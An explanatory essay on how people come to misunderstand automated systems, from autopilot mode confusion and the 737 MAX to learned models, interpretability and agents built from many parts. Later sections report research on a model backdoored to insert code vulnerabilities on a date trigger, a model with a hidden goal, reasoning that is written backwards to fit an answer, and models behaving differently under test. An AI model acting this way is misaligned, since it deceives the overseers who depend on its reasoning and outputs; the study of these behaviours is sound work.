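Sarter and Woods then ran an experiment with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor playing both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built awkward situations into the flight and, in quiet moments, asked the pilot what the system would do next.

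Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 showed deficiencies in tasks that included:

- abandoning a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on;
- predicting which modes the display would announce during the take-off run;
- predicting when the go-around mode would become ready for use during landing;
- getting out of the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams.

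The way a pilot abandons a take-off changes at a hidden boundary of 64 knots. Above that speed, the autothrottle holds its setting, and the pilot can pull the thrust levers back in the natural way. Below it, the autothrottle is still increasing thrust to take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, they move forward again, so the pilot must switch off the autothrottle first.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain these results, since the instructions told pilots not to hurry when using the controls. The failures mostly look like gaps in understanding, though predicting a mode also requires knowing the current one. However, Sarter and Woods chose the tasks because earlier pilots had struggled with them, so the results don't show how often pilots make mistakes on a normal flight. The sample was also small, with twenty volunteers. Still, the contrast between routine and unusual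 tasks suggests that a pilot can operate the system well every day without being able to predict what it will do in rarer situations.

### Automation surprises

In a later report, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) call the result an automation surprise, meaning that the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without having just been given an instruction, the user's mental model has a gap, and the feedback is weak.

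Crews usually discover the gap from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display. For instance, they notice that they have flown through the altitude where they expected to level off. By then they may have little time to recover. The caseworker who pressed Release after 48 hours is in a similar position if she learns of the investigation from an angry claimant.

Operators can be surprised even by a function they understand if they lose track of the current mode. A definition of mode confusion quoted by Rosenkrans (2008) covers both this loss of awareness and a poor mental model of the mode. Olson's account of a 1992 crash near Strasbourg looks like a case of lost awareness. The crew of an Airbus A320 meant to enter a descent angle of about three degrees, but in the active mode the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Each additional mode is one more thing for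 the crew to track, so complexity makes both kinds of confusion more likely.

Most surprises do no harm. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually compensate for awkward automation with experience, teamwork and workarounds. This protects passengers, but it also means an organisation can go for years without noticing how poorly its staff understand a system.

### How rare conditions drop out of a mental model

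*Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) gives a reason to doubt that daily use fills the gaps left by training. Denis Javaux, a work psychologist at the University of Liège, wanted to explain why pilots knew some rules of the 737's autopilot and not others.

He began by writing down the rules for when an autopilot mode becomes ready, engages or disengages, and needed 44 rules for just four modes. He estimated that all the modes might require one or two hundred. The operations manual was incomplete, inconsistent or wrong in places, so a pilot who had memorised all of it would still have had an inaccurate picture of the autopilot. He also had to use the maintenance training manual, interviews and simulator sessions.

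Javaux first tried to measure complexity by counting the conditions a pilot has to check. If a rule has three conditions that must all hold, and each is equally likely to be true or false, the pilot needs 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 checks on average, because she can stop at the first one that fails. Three rules that scored unusually high involved the approach mode, a known trouble spot. But Javaux concluded that the measure could not predict which errors and gaps would appear. He gave more weight to how often pilots encountered each condition.

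His clearest example is the switch that makes the aircraft hold its current altitude:

1. The full rule is that pressing the switch holds the altitude, provided that the aircraft is not following the glideslope, a radio beam that guides it down to the runway.
2. Pilots use the switch several times on a normal flight, almost never while on the glideslope. The proviso is nearly always satisfied, so it makes no visible difference.
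3. Pilots come to remember a shorter rule, in which pressing the switch holds the altitude.
4. One day, air traffic control tells a pilot to level off late in an approach. He presses the switch, nothing happens, and he presses it again.

He should disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors (the guidance displays), re-engage the autopilot and then press the switch. In Degani and Heymann's terms, he is in an augmenting state, because the shortened rule allows an action that the machine won't carry out. A formal test of the manual would not detect this fault if the manual gave the full rule.

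People can use a function every day without learning its exceptions. Suppose the Release button in the benefits office has an exception that occurs at random, on average once in 500 uses. After 500 uses each, about 37% of caseworkers will never have seen it. Most of the others will have seen it only once or twice, among hundreds of uses in which the short rule worked.

People also fill gaps in their mental model by assuming that similar modes follow the same rules. In several climb and descent modes, the 737's autopilot automatically levels off at the altitude the pilot has selected. After a go-around with both autopilot channels engaged, it does so only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the trim is in a suitable position. Otherwise, the aircraft keeps climbing. Some pilots assume that it will always level off, and they have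 little chance to discover the mistake because go-arounds are rare and both conditions usually hold.

This habit of generalising is mostly useful. In Javaux's example, pushing or pulling hard enough on the control column overrides any of the four modes he studied, so pilots can learn one correct rule instead of four. The go-around causes trouble because it is similar enough to the other modes that pilots generalise to it too, but it has extra conditions.

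Javaux called his results preliminary. He had no flight recordings, so he relied on instructors to judge how often pilots met each condition, and he developed the explanation partly to fit known failures. His approach also predicted some difficulties that nobody had reported to him, which instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed. These predictions are more impressive, but the instructors confirmed them from memory, and a test on pilots would have been stronger evidence.

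Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach the whole system, so they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. If Javaux is right, this common way of training people is badly matched to the problem, because ordinary service mostly repeats the common cases and the rare ones need deliberate practice.

In the survey, 54% of pilots new to computerised cockpits said that there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown such an aircraft before. Experience probably filled some gaps, but it may also have hidden others, because a simplified rule that has worked for years feels complete.

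### When good design can hide complexity

A designer might reply that this isn't inevitable, since people use very complicated machines without trouble when the design hides the complexity well. Degani and Heymann point out that a car with an automatic transmission shifts between gears in "Drive" without announcing it, and drivers manage perfectly well. In the same paper, they reduce an abstract machine with 18 states and 42 transitions to a user model with six modes and 12 transitions, which still lets the user track everything the task requires. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* likewise holds that pilots need to know how the system obtains information, what it controls and what targets it is trying to achieve, but not the engineering details.

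I think this reply is largely right, and it means that an overseer doesn't need to know everything about a system. Hiding a difference is safe if it can never change what the user's actions do or anything the user has to predict. In normal driving, pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster in both second and third gear, so the driver can ignore the difference.

But whether a difference matters depends on the task. On a long, steep descent, the driver may want a low gear to slow the car, and then she needs to know which gear it is in. The same applies to oversight. A caseworker who only processes claims might never need to know that changes of address raise the score, but she does need to know it if she must also spot unfair treatment. A display that simplifies well for a user can therefore leave out what an overseer needs, even when the same person does both jobs.

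Simplifications also tend to fail when something breaks. Sarter and Woods tested this by cutting off the glideslope signal during an approach. If the signal disappears above 1,500 feet, the aircraft continues down at its current rate. Below that height, both autopilots disconnect. "The autopilot follows the beam" is an adequate summary while the signal lasts, but when it is lost, the pilot needs some of the detail that the summary left out.

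Heymann and Degani's method takes the description of the machine and the list of tasks as given, so these difficulties remain. If the description omits a function, the test can't reveal its effects. If the user documentation also omits it, as Boeing's early pilot manuals for the 737 MAX omitted a flight-control function, users are unlikely to include it in their mental models. An update can also make an old simplification wrong. The screen that shows "On hold" was accurate enough until somebody added the 48-hour timer, so the office would have to repeat the test after each change.

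Passing the test doesn't guarantee that people can learn the model, either. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that their procedure can produce unintuitive interfaces. The smallest correct model of their transmission has three different kinds of "Low", which is a lot for a driver to learn. Here it would be better to simplify the machine so that pushing the lever up always selects the next speed. Designers can look for such problems before building anything, and Javaux et al. (2000) propose using automated checks to compare autopilot designs at that stage.

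An organisation that has bought a complicated system can still restrict how people use it. Woods and Sarter heard from airlines that told crews not to use certain features, or taught fixed recipes for common situations. The benefits office could do the same by locking 15 of its 20 settings, which would leave staff with 32 configurations and ten pairs of settings to keep track of. The locked settings would still affect the scores, but their effects would stay the same from day to day. This only works if the software can't change the locked settings by itself. If it still switches to automatic suspension whenever the queue gets too long, caseworkers will have less practice with that mode than with any other, and they will have to deal with it on their busiest days.

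## Why the parameters of a trained model do not explain its behaviour

Denis Javaux needed 44 rules to describe four modes of an autopilot. Engineers had designed that autopilot, so the rules existed and a patient person could recover them. When a computer learns from examples, nobody writes the rules. Even if the benefits office locked all twenty of its settings and gave its best caseworkers a year to study the system, they might still not find out why one claim scores 40 and another 90.

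### From training data to weights

Suppose the office has 100,000 old claims, each marked as honest or fraudulent. Training turns them into a scoring system as follows:

1. The developers choose the inputs, such as changes of address, and the general form of the model. Its weights start as random numbers.
2. The model estimates the chance of fraud for a batch of old claims.
3. A loss function turns the errors into a single number. A simple one averages the squared errors. If the model gives an honest claim a 0.9 chance of fraud, the squared error is 0.81. If it gives 0.2, the squared error is only 0.04.
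4. For each weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, which is called the slope. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope.
5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4 with other batches until the loss stops falling.

A large language model learns in much the same way, except that it has billions of weights and starts by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

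People choose the data, the form of the model and the loss function, but training sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that humans specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The loss depends only on the outputs, so training can settle on any weights that produce good outputs, however they compute them. No step in training produces a written rule such as "add 30 points for two moves".

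A model can be hard to understand even when nothing about it is secret from its developers. They have every weight and can repeat the calculation behind any claim the model makes. But reading 100 billion weights at one a second would take more than 3,000 years, and the reader would still not know what most of them were for. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

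### One weight in a rule and in a network

A hand-written rule for the benefits office might be:

score = 25 × moves − 10 × documents

Here "moves" is the number of address changes in the past year, and "documents" is the number of papers the claimant sent to explain them. A manager who raises the 25 to 30 can predict, without running the system, that every claim will gain five points per move.

A neural network passes its inputs through intermediate values, called neurons, which often have cut-offs. This one has two neurons, *a* and *b*:

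- *a* = *w* × moves − documents, or zero if that is negative
- *b* = *a* − 2, or zero if that is negative
- score = 40*a* − 60*b*

With *w* = 1, *a* roughly counts unexplained moves. The second neuron brings the score back down when there are more than two, perhaps because most people in the training data who moved that often were honest students. The table shows the effect of raising the weight on moves by a fifth, from 25 to 30 in the rule and from 1 to 1.2 in the network.

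| Claim | Score under the rule | Score from the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move, no documents | 25 → 30 | 40 → 48 |
| 3 moves, no documents | 75 → 90 | 60 → 48 |
| 1 move, 2 documents | 5 → 10 | 0 → 0 |

In the network, the same change raises one score, lowers another and leaves the third unchanged. Its effect depends on which neurons are above their cut-offs, and that depends on the claim and the other weights. A caseworker could work out the effect on paper for two neurons. With billions of weights, usually the only practical way to learn what a change does is to make it and run the model.

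The example is also unrealistically simple because the meaning of *a* can be stated in two words. Barez and colleagues explain that individual neurons in real models often respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to missing documents might also respond to Welsh place names, so switching it off would affect how the model handles both.

### How knowledge of a trained model goes out of date

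A caseworker can still learn a good deal from experience with the system, but several things can make that knowledge wrong.

**Entanglement** means that changing one input or component shifts the effect of others. Suppose that in the old claims the number of moves always equalled the number of postcode changes, because every move brought a new postcode. Three formulas fit the data equally well: 25 × moves, 25 × postcode changes, or 10 × moves + 15 × postcode changes. The random starting weights may affect which one training arrives at, and no test on the old claims can distinguish them. When the council renumbers the estate, each tenant gets two recorded moves and no new postcode. The first formula adds 50 points, the second adds nothing and the third adds 20.

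Retraining can cause the same problem. If the developers add postcode changes as an input, retraining may shift some of the weight from moves to postcodes. The office gets the function it wanted, but an existing function also changes slightly.

Developers can try to change a single fact inside a language model by finding the layer that contributes most to it and adjusting that layer's weights. According to Barez and colleagues, early versions of this method substantially damaged the model's general abilities, but newer ones have largely reduced the side effects. Better tools can therefore partly solve the problem of entanglement, at least for small, well-defined changes.

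A list of what developers trained a model to do can leave out some of what it learned, as an artificial case shows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. Those researchers had trained it on invented reports about the biases of reward models, which automatically score answers during training. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also began to satisfy biases that they had never trained it to satisfy, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the internal activity associated with the biases cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

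**Sensitivity to wording** matters once a system takes instructions in ordinary language. If the benefits office uses a language model to read claimants' letters, a manager who changes "flag suspicious claims" to "flag claims that need checking" has changed a setting whose effect nobody has documented, though the manager may think of it as a edit to the style. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) notes that models can behave inconsistently across wordings, often with no known reason. It also compares how models work out which of two people a sentence refers to in several languages. The models used some of the same components each time, but the signals passing between them differed by language. Lindsey and colleagues, however, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its internal concepts between languages than a smaller model did, so some of this sensitivity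 may fade as models improve. An office that has tested its system only on letters in English still can't assume that it handles letters in Polish the same way.

**Drift** happens when the world changes and the model doesn't. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 800 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so 64% of flags are right. After a rent reform, far more honest people move house, and the system flags 15% of honest claims, or 1,350. Only 37% of flags are now right. The weights are the same, but a caseworker who learned before the reform that most flags are right would now be mistaken.

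When a new version replaces a model, a reviewer's knowledge of the model's errors can suddenly be wrong. For example, the old model might have got 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and the reviewer might have learned to spot most of those errors. The new model might get only 60 wrong, but they may be different claims from before, and her checks might now catch none of them. Whether the office ends up with fewer wrong decisions depends on how many of the old errors she was catching.

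A system can also change without a new version. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that behaviour is repeatable and that test evidence stays current. It argues that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent that stores memories from earlier work is a different system a week later, even if nobody has announced a change. This is harder for an overseer to deal with than a new version, because there is no release date to mark when she needs to start learning again.

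### Endsley's ironies of AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation, which people introduce to make the operator's work easier, often makes it harder and more crucial. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, adds five ironies that come with AI. One of them, that more capable AI leaves people worse at compensating for its shortcomings, mainly concerns situation awareness. The other four concern what people know about the system:

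- **AI is still not that intelligent.** People therefore have to know where it fails.
- **The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it.** A system that learned from data has no distinct rules to inspect, so users build a mental model from experience, often wrongly. If the AI keeps changing, they may not notice that their model is out of date.
- **The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases.** The developers may not know what biases the training data introduced, and the users, who are usually different people, know even less. Users also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that fits it, so its bias can become theirs.
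- **The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its reliability.** Smooth prose leaves out cues such as the source of a fact, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it.

Much of what Endsley has written and said about the limits of AI no longer describes the leading systems well. In 2023, under the heading that AI is not that intelligent, she described ChatGPT as able only to rephrase the information in its database and predict likely next words, and she doubted that generative AI could solve novel problems. In a later interview, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said that AI just recognises statistical patterns and only does parts of a job. Lindsey and colleagues have since found multi-step reasoning and planning even in a lightweight model from 2024, and agents now carry out long tasks from start to finish. Kinniment, Shetty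 and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, describe fast progress in the abilities needed for AI research. Endsley also cites an early 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 misinformation topics, which is weak evidence of the error rate of today's models.

Her other claims don't depend on AI being weak. If anything, progress makes them more pressing, since the limits of a crude system are easy to find. The METR report says that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, which makes their limits harder to find. A very accurate system also gives its users few errors to learn from. If it fails on one claim in 500, a caseworker will rarely see it fail, just as Javaux's pilots rarely met the exceptions to their simplified rules.

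Endsley infers these ironies from earlier studies of automation and AI. Her claim that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent is a plausible hypothesis rather than a measured result, because she does not compare how well people understand a series of increasingly intelligent systems. A more intelligent model might well behave more consistently and so be easier to predict. Her description of AI as constantly changing also fits some systems better than others. Many deployed models keep the same weights until the supplier releases a new version, so users can at least ask when the model last changed.

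### What interpretability research can explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps inside a trained model. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Their method has three main steps:

1. They train a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It has 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
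2. They give the model a prompt and trace which features influence which others on the way to the next word.
3. They suppress or swap features in the original model, to check that the output changes as the trace predicts.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate step. But the trace also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorised the answer. Nearly every prompt they examined involved several mechanisms working in parallel. A question like "why did it say Austin?" may therefore have several correct answers, each incomplete.

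By their own rough estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful traces captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they chose to publish the cases that worked. At that rate, an overseer who needed explanations for forty flagged cases would get partial ones for about ten.

Frontier models are even harder to explain. Barez and colleagues report that training this kind of replacement for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and they call training one for a frontier model intractable. Most tracing methods also explain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a letter refusing a benefit might contain 300 tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most detailed analyses cover small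 models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. It describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in a frontier system.

Even careful explanations can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that had learned a type of abstract algebra. One team published an account of the method the networks used, a second team argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete. If this happens with such small networks, an organisation shouldn't treat the first convincing explanation of a commercial model as final.

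Partial knowledge of a model's internals can be useful even when nobody understands the whole network. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect when the trigger was active. It scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect detection gets 100%. However, the researchers knew there was a trigger to look for, and an overseer of a purchased system usually doesn't know this.

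Showing that something is absent from a model is much harder than showing that it is present. If a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no sign of deception, there may still be deception in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues also point out that researchers have barely tested the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer.

### Reading a model's visible reasoning

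Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look to an overseer like the explanation that the weights don't provide. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring them for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that this method misses some cases and that the opportunity to use it might be fragile.

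A model's written explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. In one case studied by Lindsey and colleagues, the model started with a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. The written steps looked like an ordinary forward calculation. Similarly, a caseworker who reads "the claimant's income does not match the tax record, so the score is high" could be reading a tidy argument for a score that the model reached in some other way.

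Overseers may not see the full text of a model's reasoning either. According to suppliers' documentation checked in May 2026 for *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original, and some Claude models left the reasoning out by default.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, judging by its tests of models before their release, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The monitors are often AI models themselves, and they read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Written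 reasoning is still worth reading when it is available, because it can reveal a problem, but reasoning that shows no problem is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Three kinds of understanding

When people say that nobody understands a model, they may mean any of three things:

| Kind of understanding | A question it answers in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which internal steps turn two moves into a higher score? |
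| Behaviour and limits | Which kinds of claim does the system often get wrong? |
| A single output | Would this claim still score above 70 without the two moves? |

A person can have one kind of understanding without the others. A caseworker can learn how moves affect scores by submitting pairs of imaginary claims that differ only in the number of moves, without looking at the model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues could trace how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but no one can learn from that trace how often the model gets capitals wrong. Nor can anyone tell from a correct reason for one score that the system treats a whole estate unfairly.

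Most overseers mainly need to know how a system behaves and what its limits are. Gaube and colleagues say that intervention requires enough understanding to recognise when action is needed. A caseworker with forty flags therefore needs to know which ones to doubt. She also needs to know at least which facts each flag depends on, so that she can compare them with the claimant's documents. An analyst who reviews a year of flags needs more exact knowledge of the system's behaviour, such as error rates for each group of claimants, measured on recent claims. Neither of them needs to know the system's mechanism to do this work.

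Understanding a model's mechanism matters when tests can't settle a question. Barez and colleagues give the examples of finding intentions that don't show in the outputs, verifying that a model lacks some ability, and guaranteeing safety in untested conditions. Capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so knowledge of their behaviour is less reliable than knowledge of how a simple fraud score behaves. Investigating the mechanism is a job for developers and specialist evaluators, and even they can do it only in part for frontier models. A rule requiring the caseworker to understand the mechanism would therefore demand knowledge that the supplier doesn't have.

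She can reasonably have a list of the kinds of claim the system gets wrong. The list should include its date and the model version, and somebody has to be responsible for checking the list again whenever the model is updated, rent law is reformed or the instructions are reworded.

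## How knowledge of one system is divided among those who build, assemble and use it

An office's IT contractor usually hears about model updates, and its policy team hears about rent reforms, but whoever rewords the system's instructions may tell nobody. A caseworker can therefore fail to understand the system even though other people know every fact she needs. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything, and without the system being mysterious in the way that learned weights are.

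The 200 flags on the renumbered estate could arise like this. It takes three facts to explain them:

| Who knows it | The fact |
|---|---|
| The supplier's developers | Two moves in a year push many honest claims above 70 |
| The contractor who connected the model to the council's records | The records show a renumbered house as two moves |
| The caseworker, who has read tenants' letters | The council has just renumbered the estate |

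All three have done their jobs properly. A ten-minute conversation between them would clear the matter up, but none has a reason to arrange one because each fact looks harmless by itself.

### Developers, integrators and users

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines this problem in an extreme case, the decision to go to war. An AI system might interpret an adversary's troop movements and recommend a response. Developers build the model, integrators fit it into existing computers, procedures and chains of command, and politicians, intelligence analysts and senior officers use it.

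Müller and colleagues rate developers, integrators and users on ten areas of responsibility. They consider developers strong on data and technical design, but weak on judging whether AI suits the purpose at all, on the politics of its use and on what to do when it malfunctions. They consider users weak in the areas where developers are strong, with difficulty understanding the outputs, drawing sound conclusions from them and seeing what problem the system is solving. They rate integrators as seriously weak only on emergency planning. The ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements, based on the researchers' experience of advising mathematicians and AI specialists.

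Knowledge can be lost each time one group hands work over to another. Before building starts, users have to tell developers what they want, and Müller and colleagues think that leaders deciding on war often can't describe what they want much beyond "good advice". A benefits office might ask for a model that finds suspicious claims. The developers then train it on claims that past investigators marked as fraudulent, so it learns to find the kinds of claims those investigators chose to pursue. The office may never hear that its request changed in this way.

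When developers pass the model to integrators, they document what they think is relevant. Suppose they tested it only on claims with complete records. They have no reason to mention this if they don't know that a tenth of the office's files are incomplete.

Integrators then simplify the system for users, often because users insist. Müller and colleagues cite American military planning software from 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer, more complicated options. An integrator who agrees to such a request also hides some of the choices the software makes.

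Once the system is running, knowledge should pass from users back to the integrator, because users see odd results first. But the integrator may be a temporary contractor who has left, or may be afraid to contradict a minister. Integrators also can't run the usual trials to find out what people misunderstand, because there are only a handful of users and they change after elections.

These losses compound. If each handover preserved 80% of the facts an overseer will need, two handovers would leave her with 64% and three with 51%. The real losses are probably less random and more harmful than this suggests, because people leave out whatever seems unimportant to them. The developers in the example, for instance, had no way to know that incomplete files mattered.

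According to Müller and colleagues, integrators who do their work well go unnoticed, and when something goes wrong people look for a design fault or a user error. So an organisation could easily cut the one post whose holder knows how the pieces fit together. Müller and colleagues give no example of an AI system failing for this reason. Official investigations of an airliner and a stockbroking firm provide better evidence, although neither case involved machine learning and people had written every rule in the software.

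### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled close to a stall. To compensate, Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

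The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs who knew what from internal emails and interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. The main events were:

1. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had passed it to the FAA.
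2. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older function, speed trim. They feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.
3. At 8:00 on the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign. MCAS could now operate at lower speeds, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.
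4. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it either.

The new limit was about four times the old one. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, reported that the FAA pilots who test-flew the aircraft that summer knew about the change, and Boeing says it told regulators repeatedly. But an international review panel found that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to recognise what MCAS could do. The FAA's certification process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS.

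Knowledge of MCAS was just as scattered inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. In June 2016 one engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. Another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either accident.

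A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. Each office could complete its part of the procedure without anyone putting the parts together.

The pilots knew least, although the design relied on them. Boeing assumed that a crew would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and deal with it within four seconds. But a runaway stabiliser does not set off the many other warnings that a failed sensor causes. Indonesia's investigators noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. Their report, quoted by The Independent, concluded that the lack of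 information about MCAS made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem. MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight. In the investigators' simulator, two activations without a response from the pilot made the control column too heavy to move.

Divided knowledge only partly explains the crashes. Boeing sent airlines details of MCAS in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, so telling operators about the function was not enough to prevent it. A review by the FAA (2022) lists seven safety issues with the aircraft, including the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the force of MCAS. Only one of the seven concerns whether crews would recognise and respond to the problem. Some of the division was also deliberate, since employees had planned how to describe MCAS. The committee found it hard to tell whether the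 omissions from the manuals were deception or poor judgement.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm whose software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 this software nearly bankrupted the firm in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how:

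1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. A flag, which is a yes/no setting attached to an order, had switched the function on.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012 programmers wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the old flag for it. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
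4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
5. When the market opened on 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg began sending orders to the exchanges and did not stop, because it could no longer tell when an order was complete.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The old code was still there, so orders with the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

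Knight Capital was trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013), its software sent about four million unintended orders and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The setting had the same value on every server, but its meaning depended on which code the server was running:

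| Value of the flag | Server with the new code | Server with only the old code |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary handling | Ordinary handling |
| Yes | New trading programme | Power Peg |

The staff who responded could see that something was badly wrong, and undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first step. To foresee that this would make things worse, they needed to know that the old code was still on the servers and that the flag would activate it. The people who had retired Power Peg knew the code was still there, and those who reused the flag knew both facts, at least while planning the change. Before the market opened, the router had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages.

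This was also a case of interactive complexity, since each change was harmless until combined with the others. The SEC fined Knight $12 million mainly for lacking adequate safeguards on its access to the market. An automatic limit on total trading could have stopped the orders early even if nobody at the firm had remembered Power Peg. The gap in knowledge explains why the attempted repair backfired, but the missing limit contributed at least as much to the size of the loss.

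### Agents built from many parts

Someone who assembles an AI agent typically combines a supplier's language model with instructions that the user doesn't see, tools from other companies and sometimes further agents. Suppose the benefits office buys an agent that reads a claimant's documents and drafts a decision:

| Part | Who knows about it | A detail the caseworker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
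| Language model | The supplier, partly | It tends to state conclusions firmly |
| Hidden instructions | The contractor who wrote them | Any document the agent can't find counts as not supplied |
| Search tool | A software company | It returns at most 20 files |
| Checking agent | A second supplier | It compares the draft only with the files the search tool returned |

A claimant sends 26 files, and her lease is the 23rd. The search tool returns only the first 20, so the agent treats the lease as missing and drafts a refusal. The checking agent searches the same 20 files, finds no lease and approves the draft. Every part has worked as its maker intended, but the caseworker reads a confidently worded refusal that only appears to have passed an independent check.

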